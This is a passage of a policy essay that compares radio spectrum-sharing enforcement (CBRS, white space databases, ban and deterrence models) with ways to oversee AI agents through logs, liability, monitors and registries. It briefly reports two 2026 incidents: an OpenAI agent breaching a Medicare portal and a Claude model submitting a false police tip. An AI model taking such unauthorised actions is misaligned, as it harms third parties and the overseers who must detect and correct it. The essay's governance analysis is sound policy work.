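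S ≥ 1 / (a × c × b)

This has the same form as the simplified rule. With b = 1 and c = 0.8, a ban of 2.5 periods protects an incumbent that transmits half the time, but an incumbent that transmits 5 percent of the time needs a ban of 25 periods. The regulator sets the ban before it knows which incumbent a radio will encounter, so it has to choose the longer ban.

That choice hurts honest radios near a busy incumbent. If the system wrongly bars them 10 percent of the time that the incumbent transmits, a 25-period ban leaves them free to operate only 44 percent of the time. They would do better to stay in their second band, and the gaps in the incumbent's band would go unused. Even ignoring the time spent checking, they would return only if the error rate fell below 4 percent. Better evidence therefore benefits honest users at least as much as victims. For the same reason, Woyach doubts that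 bans can protect users such as emergency services, which transmit rarely but urgently. Such users may need a beacon that clears the band or a band of their own.

Incumbents can distort the evidence too, since one that wants the band to itself could report interference that never happened. Woyach suggests penalising the incumbent for each report, perhaps with a short ban of its own. If the penalty is too severe, however, the incumbent will not report real interference.

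Woyach prefers bans to fines partly because a rich user may treat a fine as a price, as some parents do when a school charges them for collecting their children late. A ban removes the benefit itself, but it also cuts off the radio's customers, who did nothing wrong, and has no effect on an operator who can switch on another radio under a new name.

### Enforcement without a government

Bustamante, Park and colleagues' *Agent-Based Modelling Approach for Developing Enforcement Mechanisms in Spectrum Sharing Scenarios* uses a simulation to test whether users could enforce the rules themselves. It models the 1695 to 1710 MHz band, where mobile phones share frequencies with ground stations that receive weather satellite signals. (The "agents" are simple simulated phones and stations, not AI agents.) The ground station has an inner zone where phones may not transmit and an outer zone where only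 a few may transmit at once.

The researchers borrowed the phones' behaviour from studies of tax evasion. A phone breaks the rules if it believes that its chance of punishment is less than:

1 / (1 + fd / (1 + r)^t)

Here f is the penalty, d the detection rate, t the delay before punishment, and r the phone's discount rate. With f = 10, d = 0.5 and r = 0.2, immediate punishment deters every phone whose own estimate of its chance of being caught is at least 17 percent. If punishment is delayed by ten periods, only phones with an estimate of at least 55 percent comply.

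The simulations covered 11,520 runs. In the government version, an outside authority set the zones and detection rates. Violations were rare only when penalties were high and immediate and phones gave future outcomes full weight. Middling values for these settings produced almost as many violations as the worst values. Detection rates of 50 percent or less led to nearly twice as many violations as rates of 75 percent or more. Phones also broke the rules more often when they had the exact detection rate than when they had to estimate it, although some that estimated it still broke the rules when detection was almost certain.

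In the version without a government, the satellite station monitored its own zones, enlarging them after interference and shrinking them otherwise. Larger zones were harder to monitor, so the station's detection rate fell as they grew. In most runs, the zones settled at a stable size. Runs that began with the smallest zones did best, with no interference about a quarter of the time, and the starting size mattered more than the quality of the detection equipment. Bustamante and colleagues interpret a small zone as a sign of trust that the phones reciprocate with good behaviour.

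A simpler explanation is that a smaller zone has less forbidden ground to enter and a higher detection rate, since the phones' decision rule doesn't include trust. The version without a government also kept the penalties and punishment delays, but the study doesn't explain who would impose them on a stranger's phone. The study therefore supports fast and reliable detection more than doing without a regulator.

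### Two incidents in 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. No one told the government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) that the tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip was one of the unintended actions that Anthropic disclosed in October, when it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

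The radar engineers could see the interference on their screens but did not know who was causing it. In Philadelphia, the police apparently had a tip that looked like ordinary spam, while the company responsible had the records that explained it. An on/off test would not have helped, because the action was over within moments. Victims of an agent therefore depend much more on records than victims of interference do.

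In the satellite study, late punishment weakens deterrence because future penalties count for less in a phone's decisions. But a large company that discounts money at 10 percent a year would value a fine due in three months only about 2 percent less than one due today. With AI agents, the greater danger is that during the delay the victim cannot close the hole in its website and other copies of the agent may keep using it.

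### Who bears the penalty

The FCC fines the operator of a radio and can refuse to certify a manufacturer's equipment, but its penalties are not meant to deter the radio itself. Penalties for an AI agent's rule-breaking could target the agent, its principal or the developer of its model.

Barring the agent can stop further harm, as suspending a base station does, but it is much less likely to deter. The loss in Woyach's model matters because the radio's owner wants to keep transmitting with that radio, whereas someone can restart a banned agent under a new name within seconds. If k is the owner's loss from getting a new identity, a ban never causes a loss greater than k, however long it lasts. To deter in the simplified case, k would have to be worth at least ten periods of use. A deposit, a verified identity or a waiting period for newcomers could raise k enough, though each would also burden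 honest newcomers. These conclusions about agents are inferred from the radio model.

The principal has money and a reputation to lose, and chooses the agent's task and permissions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. *Responsible AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2025) similarly opposes legal personhood for agents. But the shop owner in the earlier example could hardly predict that an agent looking for suppliers would break into a database.

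The developer can correct a fault in every copy of a model, which no single principal can do. But it may have little control over how a customer configures the agent, and even less over a model that people download and modify. The radar rules suggest dividing responsibility so that a principal who switches off a safeguard answers for the result, while a developer answers for a safeguard that fails in normal use or is too easy to switch off. In Philadelphia, the question of who is responsible barely arises, because Anthropic was running its own model.

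### Keeping and reading logs

Chan, Ezell and colleagues proposed in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) that companies identify agents, monitor them in real time and record their activity. The European Union's AI Act (2024) more narrowly requires companies to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. Logs kept that long would have covered both delays in 2026. But logs are useful only if someone reads them, and many general-purpose agents fall outside the high-risk category.

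Automated monitoring brings back the problem of wrongful punishment. Suppose one run in 1,000 breaks a rule, and a monitor catches 90 percent of those runs but also flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 runs, it would correctly flag nine and wrongly flag about 100. Suspending every flagged agent would punish about eleven innocent principals for each guilty one, so a person would have to check each flag before an agent is suspended.

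Chan, Ezell and colleagues also discuss how logging could affect privacy and the concentration of power. An agent's log may contain its principal's letters, purchases and medical questions, and a few large companies could end up holding millions of these logs. Keeping logs with the principal would reduce this risk, but a dishonest principal could delete them. The agent should not be able to edit its logs.

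Reporting duties are meant to shorten the delay. A 2025 California law gives large AI developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. The definition mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it probably would not include a minor breach or a false tip. A lower threshold would catch such cases but also bring in many trivial reports.

### Liability and the incentive to stay silent

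In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive that would have made it easier to prove that an AI system caused harm, but abandoned it in 2025 for lack of agreement. The EU's revised rules on defective products cover software sold after 9 December 2026. They compensate only individuals, mainly for injuries, damaged property and lost data, so a police department could not use them to claim for wasted time.

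Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes punitive damages for cases in which a developer's system caused modest harm but could easily have caused a disaster, and compulsory insurance so that developers can pay. This would fill a real gap, since ordinary damages for a minor breach would be too small to change a large company's behaviour. One objection is that courts would have to put a price on a disaster that never happened. Another is that such damages could drive out small developers while large ones absorbed the cost.

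Economists have a simpler way to adjust damages for offenders who escape detection. They divide the harm by the chance of being caught. If that chance is 5 percent, a $25,000 harm would lead to damages of $500,000. A company that a court wrongly held responsible would then pay twenty times the harm, just as a long ban also penalises radios that followed the rules.

Heavy penalties may also discourage companies from looking for violations or admitting to them. This matters more for agents than for radar interference, because the company's own records may be the only evidence. A regulator could offer a lower penalty for self-reporting. But if a company believes there is a 5 percent chance that anyone else will find out, reporting saves it money on average only if the reduced penalty is less than 5 percent of the full one. If inspections raised that chance to 50 percent, the regulator could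 charge up to half the full penalty and reporting would still be cheaper.

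## Who runs the databases and how the schemes have fared

Private companies run the databases, while the FCC writes the rules for shared bands and fines operators who break them. The agency therefore doesn't have to staff a round-the-clock service for hundreds of thousands of radios, but it depends on companies that sometimes make mistakes or leave the business.

### What an administrator must do

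Under the CBRS rules in the eCFR, the FCC approves a SAS administrator for five years and may renew the approval. The administrator can charge its users a reasonable fee. The FCC will review the fee on request and can order the administrator to change it. The administrator must assign frequencies without discriminating between users and keep most records for at least five years. If someone claims that an entry is wrong, the administrator must check it and correct or remove it if necessary.

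Competing administrators must give one another the information they need to coordinate their stations. They must also enforce the same protected area around a priority licensee. Otherwise an operator could choose whichever administrator calculated the smallest area.

An administrator that does not continue after its term must transfer its records to another approved company, and may charge a reasonable price for doing so. The transfer includes the list of registered stations and the internet addresses they use to reach the system. The addresses allow the new company to serve existing stations without anyone reprogramming them. The white space rules have similar terms.

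Newcomers to the band pay the fees, while the Navy neither pays a SAS nor chooses one. A SAS could therefore attract business by letting its customers transmit at slightly higher power than its rivals allow, and the incumbents would bear the risk. The shared nightly calculation reduces this incentive but does not remove it. Broadband Breakfast's *Federated Looking to Boost CBRS Capacity* (2026) describes a tool from Federated Wireless, the largest administrator, that uses machine learning to estimate the power limits and empty margins each radio needs. The company says the tool can open up 50 percent more spectrum in some cases. Better predictions could recover much of the spectrum wasted through caution, but Federated would be both selling the predictions and enforcing the limits, so someone else should check them.

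### Wrong channels from Nominet

In June 2018 the FCC chose Nominet, which runs the registry of .uk domain names, to operate a white space database. Nominet first had to open the database to a 45-day public trial. NAB, the broadcasters' association, raised three problems, and Nominet said it had fixed them. The FCC gave its final approval on 19 September.

NAB then paid an engineering consulting firm to check the database. According to the FCC's *Second Order on Reconsideration, Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking, and Order* (2022), NAB reported that the database listed at least one unavailable channel as available at more than three-quarters of 26 locations. Inside Towers' *NAB Says TV White Spaces Database is Full of Errors* (2018) adds that Nominet had the wrong channel for at least 200 full-power television stations. These errors were more serious than the false entries of 2015, because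 even a device that reported its position perfectly could have been assigned a channel that a local station was using.

Nominet agreed that the data were wrong and blamed the FCC's switch to a new database of television stations, which Nominet was the first company to have to use. The new database can hold several records for one station, such as its licence, a permit for planned changes, a backup transmitter and a temporary authorisation. A program that imports the data has to work out which record describes the transmitter now on the air. Nominet corrected its program on 24 October, five days after NAB complained.

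NAB had asked the FCC to revoke Nominet's approval until it fixed the errors, and to test databases more thoroughly. The FCC did not rule until January 2022, after Nominet had passed the database to another company. The FCC refused to revoke the approval because it saw no fundamental deficiency in Nominet. FCC staff had tested the import program on a trial version of the database, and Nominet had apparently left some of the updates out of the version it released.

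The FCC was reasonable not to revoke an approval over a mistake that took five days to correct. But its explanation supports NAB's complaint about testing, since the agency checked one version and radios would have used another. The FCC replied that tests with real devices, which NAB wanted, would not have prevented this error. NAB's engineers found it by looking up a few dozen locations in the released version, and the FCC could have found it the same way. The FCC also cited its 2019 rule that devices must find their own position, but that doesn't help when a database has the wrong television stations. NAB objected that licensed users should not have to spend thousands of dollars checking whether the FCC's protections work.

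### Operators that leave

The British white space scheme ended when its last database operator, the French company RED Technologies, withdrew. ISPreview's *End of the Line for TV White Space Broadband Tech* (2024) reports that RED ended its contract with Ofcom, the UK regulator, so devices that configured themselves from a database could no longer operate without a licence. Ofcom planned to repeal the regulations that had exempted them. Nobody appears to have lost a connection, since RED reported no active devices and Ofcom had no live licences. In a busy band, the same withdrawal would have forced every device to stop.

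RED also ran Nominet's former database in the United States, which fared better. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Transfer of Ownership and Administration* (2026) names Emergent Solutions, based in Ontario, as the database's new administrator from May 2026. Emergent, which already ran a similar database in Canada, accepted RED's commitments, and the FCC approved it for five years. The database has now had three owners in eight years, and devices still connect to it in the same way.

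A much larger departure is under way in CBRS, where Google will shut down its SAS on 10 June 2027. Google built the first prototype SAS and helped write the industry's standards, but it stopped accepting new customers in June 2026. Google Cloud's *Spectrum Access System has been deprecated* explains that the company wants its engineers to work on "high-impact innovation" instead. The page tells customers to export their data, choose another administrator and then remove their stations from Google's system. Google Cloud had earlier assured the same customers that "Google SAS is not being deprecated" when it retired a related planning tool.

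*Google Exiting CBRS Spectrum Management* (Neenan, 2026) quotes Michael Calabrese of New America, a think tank that supports CBRS, as "quite sure" that Google had never expected to make much money from a SAS, especially with several companies competing. Coastal sensors and nightly calculations probably cost about the same however many customers an administrator has, so the largest administrator has an advantage that grows as it wins more customers.

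Five approved companies will remain after Google leaves, and one of them, Federated Wireless, already has more than four-fifths of the CBRS market on recent figures. Federated Wireless (2025) claimed to manage over 75 percent of CBRS, and its share was about 85 percent by June 2026, according to Neenan (2026), in *CBRS Users Should Plan Early for a Spectrum Manager Switch, Federated Says*. Fierce Network's *Google exits CBRS SAS administration business* gives 83 percent, or 397,034 devices, but that many devices would be 90 percent of the total that CBRS supporters published the same month.

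Federated warned in December 2026 that a rush of late transfers from Google could interrupt service. Federated has an interest in saying so, since it hopes to win those customers, but the risk is real for a factory whose machines depend on the network. The FCC could revoke a small administrator's approval without much disruption, but it can hardly revoke Federated's now that most of the band depends on the company. It also has to act quickly when Federated has a problem. The FCC's *Order* (2026) conditionally granted Federated an emergency waiver of the incumbent protection rules on 23 July, two days after the company applied.

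### How many stations use the bands

White space never attracted many users. The United States had about 550 registered devices in 2015, and the FCC noted in 2026 that none were operating on channel 37, which it had opened to them as part of the scheme. CBRS did far better:

| Date | Active CBRS stations | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 129,782 | NTIA |
| July 2024 | 400,403 | NTIA |
| September 2024 | 409,939 | Muller |
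| September 2025 | 423,016 | Muller |
| June 2026 | over 442,000 | Groups that support CBRS |

The early figures are from NTIA's *An Analysis of Aggregate CBRS SAS Data* (2024), which used data from the administrators. It found that 67.5 percent of stations were in rural areas. About 83 percent of counties used at least one of the band's 15 channels, and 41 percent used all of them.

Growth then slowed sharply. The band gained about 78,000 stations during 2023 but only 13,000 in the year to September 2025, according to *CBRS By the Numbers* by Muller, who heads RED Technologies. In that second period, one type of fixed wireless equipment gained about 53,000 stations, while another lost 28,000 and ordinary 4G lost 20,000. Some of the slowdown therefore looks like operators replacing old equipment, which doesn't add to the total.

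The totals also overstate the number of networks because they include more powerful equipment at customers' premises, which has to register as a CBSD. About 60 percent of the stations serve fixed wireless broadband.

The bands probably differ in uptake partly because white space is scarcest in cities, where demand is highest, while CBRS offers up to 150 MHz in most of the country. CBRS also works with standard 4G and 5G equipment. Both schemes had a working database, so having one is not enough to attract users.

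### Whether the Navy has suffered interference

Supporters of CBRS often say it has never interfered with the Navy. At a panel described in the Technology Policy Institute's *CBRS in 2026* (2026), a representative of NCTA, the cable industry's association, said that users had shared the band "with no interference instances". This means nobody has reported any interference. Papadopoulos and colleagues also found no complaints in 2023.

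The lack of complaints is reasonable evidence against severe interference, which radar crews would probably notice, as the engineers in San Juan did. It is weaker evidence against a small loss of range, because a crew cannot see a target that its radar missed. The Navy might also prefer not to publish a weakness in its radars.

The military's own decisions are more convincing evidence that the earlier limits protected its radars. According to the Open Technology Institute (2024), which is part of New America, the Navy and the Department of Defense agreed to the 2024 changes that let more stations transmit near radars. They would have been unlikely to agree if the earlier, stricter limits had failed.

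The government has also paid for direct measurements. NIST describes an independent five-year project to assess how well the SASs and sensors protect military radar and to track changes in the band over time. NTIA's *Part IV*, a table of federal spending, lists an estimated cost of $16.6 million, of which the project had spent $14.2 million. But the work started late, and NIST (2024) was still presenting the test plan for the first task in September 2024, more than four years after commercial service began. The industry bases its claim on the lack of complaints, not on these measurements.

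### Who should have the band

The large mobile carriers have never liked CBRS. In 2023 their association, CTIA, told Fierce Network that CBRS "remains an unproven experiment in spectrum sharing" and that its low power rules out broad coverage. According to ITIF, supporters of exclusive licences consider the band wasted because the Navy can displace its users at any time, making it unsuitable for reliable wide-area mobile service. They also object to the small licence areas.

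Auction prices partly support this view. The CBRS priority licences raised $4.6 billion in 2020, or 22 cents per megahertz for each person covered. Licences in the neighbouring 3.45 GHz band sold for 73 to 74 cents. At that price, the CBRS licences would have raised about $15 billion. Paroma Sanyal, an economist at the Brattle Group, told the Technology Policy Institute's panel that the gap was due less to sharing itself than to uncertainty about the interference rules and about how the two lower tiers would affect each other. Sanyal added that prices don't reflect the wider benefits of many small networks.

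Supporters of CBRS point to the networks that use it. According to Neenan, New America's *The Indispensable Spectrum* (2026) found that 96.3 percent of CBRS radios used the free general tier in July 2026, slightly more than in NTIA's 2024 count. Fewer depend on it entirely. In Muller's figures for 2025, 65 percent of stations used only general access and another 31 percent combined it with a priority licence, so most licence holders evidently find the free tier worth using too. A report that supporters commissioned in 2026 found that three-quarters of the country's 1,580 private 5G networks used CBRS. CBRS users include John Deere, BMW, airports and school districts.

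At the panel, Tom Power of BigStar replied that most CBRS deployments were ordinary fixed and mobile broadband, which does not need a special sharing scheme. He argued that stronger transmitters on fewer towers could have covered rural areas more cheaply. The objection is reasonable because fixed wireless accounts for so much of the band's use. But a small rural provider might not have been able to buy an exclusive licence, and the same service from a different company is not a perfect substitute.

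Verizon and EchoStar want the FCC to raise the power limit, while T-Mobile has asked for more data first. Most other users oppose the increase, including cable companies, rural providers, an airport authority and the oil industry. They fear that each operator would raise its power because its neighbours had, the same trap as when two operators both spread across a whole band. The Open Technology Institute also expects the Navy to demand larger protection areas, which would undo the gains of 2024.

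Both available estimates of the damage from high-power stations come from opponents. CableLabs, the cable industry's laboratory, simulated networks on neighbouring channels whose timing was not synchronised with the high-power stations. The simulated networks lost 10 to 22 percent more connections, and phones that did connect lost 19 percent of their download speed and 39 percent of their upload speed. Valo Analytica (2026) calculated that converting 1.3 percent of stations to high power would reduce the band's total data rate by more than three terabits per second. That averages only about 7 megabits per second for each of the 442,000 stations, although users near a high-power station would lose much more.

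An auction could displace existing users altogether. The OnGo Alliance (2025), which represents CBRS users, estimates that moving them would cost over $12.3 billion in new equipment and compensation to licence holders, plus billions more for Navy radars. A 2025 budget law requires the government to auction 800 MHz of spectrum and does not exempt CBRS, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CBRS Proponents Reiterate Opposition to Higher Power* (2026). The FCC's proposal on power levels has been pending since 2024, and Arpan Sura of the FCC told the panel that the agency had more immediate goals.

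Neither side can show how intensively the band is used. A count of stations does not measure how much they transmit, and an auction price reflects only what bidders expected to earn. Sura asked the panel what benchmarks the FCC should apply in 2030, when priority licensees must meet their final service requirements, and nobody had a definite answer. The administrators hold coverage data that could help but have not published them. The Open Technology Institute wants stations to report the channels they actually use and neighbours to be able to see one another's locations and frequencies.

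The critics object to the low power, the small licences and the Navy's priority, all of which are decisions about who gets the spectrum. Their case does not depend on Spectrum Access Systems (SASs) failing to enforce those decisions. The difference between allocating spectrum and enforcing the allocation matters for the idea of an external envelope for AI agents.

### Who could run such a service for agents

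Agents need a central operator for fewer purposes than radios do, because a website can count and refuse its own visitors. The operator would handle tasks that no single website can, such as recognising that agents under different names belong to one principal, adding up their activity across many services and passing on orders to stop. The judgements below about what to look for in an operator are inferences from the radio schemes.

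Cloud and network companies such as Microsoft and Cloudflare already have much of the equipment needed to limit AI agents. But a cloud company earns more when agents compute more, so it has little reason to set a tight limit on computing. If it also sells its own agents, it could slow down its competitors' agents. A rule against discrimination, like the one for SASs, would help only if someone could detect a small difference in treatment among millions of requests.

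A gateway would also intrude on privacy much more than a SAS does, because it has to read the tool calls it checks, while a SAS never receives the content of a station's transmissions. Google's departure from CBRS shows that a large cloud company may drop a service that customers depend on if it contributes little to the business.

Model developers can see each step an agent takes on their servers and can stop every agent that uses a given model. They already receive the principal's data, so no additional company would have to read it. But a developer would be judging its own product, and strict enforcement could send customers to a more lenient competitor. It might also be slow to report its own failures, as in the Medicare and Philadelphia incidents.

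A developer also sees only the agents that run on its own models. Five agents on five companies' models could overload one website without any developer noticing. To notice, the developers would have to exchange data every few seconds, whereas SASs do so every night. The data would also show each developer's competitors what its customers were doing. The total would still omit agents that run on downloaded models.

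A public body would have no product to favour and could not quit over low profits. It could also require large companies to take part. But a government that kept a record of what its citizens' agents read, bought and wrote would have a powerful surveillance tool, and officials might order critics' agents to stop. Public bodies can also be slow. The FCC took more than three years to rule on the complaint about Nominet, which would be far too long for a principal whose agent had been wrongly shut out.

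An independent registry that sells neither computing nor models would have the fewest conflicts of interest. Nominet runs this kind of business for domain names. Its experience with television channels shows that a company that keeps one register well can still make basic mistakes with another.

The work would probably be best divided among several organizations. The CBRS rules already allow the FCC to split registration, data storage and answering queries among different companies. For agents, a registry could verify principals, several competing gateways could check actions, and a public regulator could test the gateways and hear appeals. The gateways would send the registry only totals, not the contents of requests. Even a total can reveal private information, since 40 requests to a divorce lawyer's website in one evening could suggest that a marriage is in trouble. The registry would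 therefore need to delete most totals soon after use, but keep some longer for appeals and audits.

Even if the work were divided among several companies, one could still take most of the market, as Federated has done despite there being six approved administrators. If agents had to stop whenever they lost contact with their gateway, a failure at that company would interrupt thousands of tasks at once, including some that are dangerous to leave half done. Users would need a second gateway ready to take over, with their registrations already on file. The rules could also require each company to set aside enough money to keep running for a year after it decides to leave. CBRS requires a departing administrator to pass on its records, but Google's customers still have to arrange their own move.

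### Why anyone would agree to it

CBRS users accepted oversight because it came with access to spectrum they wanted. Before the scheme, a factory had no general right to use these frequencies. By registering, it got a large amount of good spectrum without paying for a licence. It also could not lawfully use the band without a SAS.

Users also benefit from the limits on their neighbours. The dispute over higher power is good evidence of this, because most users are asking the FCC to keep a limit that applies to their own stations. They have invested in equipment that works only if everyone else stays within it too.

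Oversight was less successful where users gained less from it. Some operators near airport radars switched off radar avoidance, a function that mainly helped others. White space devices had to follow their database, but few people wanted what the database offered, and the scheme closed in Britain.

Unlike the factory, most principals of AI agents can already have an agent visit public websites, buy computing power and send e-mail without registering it anywhere. A register would add a condition to something they now do freely, so many would avoid it if they could.

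People who use agents would have a reason to register them where agents are currently shut out, much as CBRS users do. Suppose a supplier's website blocks all automated visitors. If it admitted registered agents at up to 100 requests an hour, a shop owner could send an agent there, and the supplier would know whom to hold responsible. A bank could likewise accept purchases only from agents with a verified principal and a spending limit. Neither arrangement would need a new law, because the supplier and the bank already control their own systems.

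Principals might also welcome common limits on the use of services that their agents overcrowd. A company whose agents cannot get through to a booking system could accept a cap on its own requests if the cap applied to everybody. Each company would still be tempted to exceed the cap, so the owner of the booking system would have to enforce it.

This approach would not protect open websites and inboxes, where an agent loses nothing by staying unregistered. Their owners could refuse all unregistered automated visitors, but people would then face more checks too. A law could require registration, but it would be harder to enforce than the CBRS rules because no regulator certifies the computers on which people run downloaded models.

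If enough websites and banks required registration, the companies running the register would gain a lot of power. A factory that loses its SAS can switch to another administrator or fall back on Wi-Fi, but a business whose agents lost their registration might be unable to order stock or answer customers. The business would need a quick way to appeal to someone other than the company that removed its agents.
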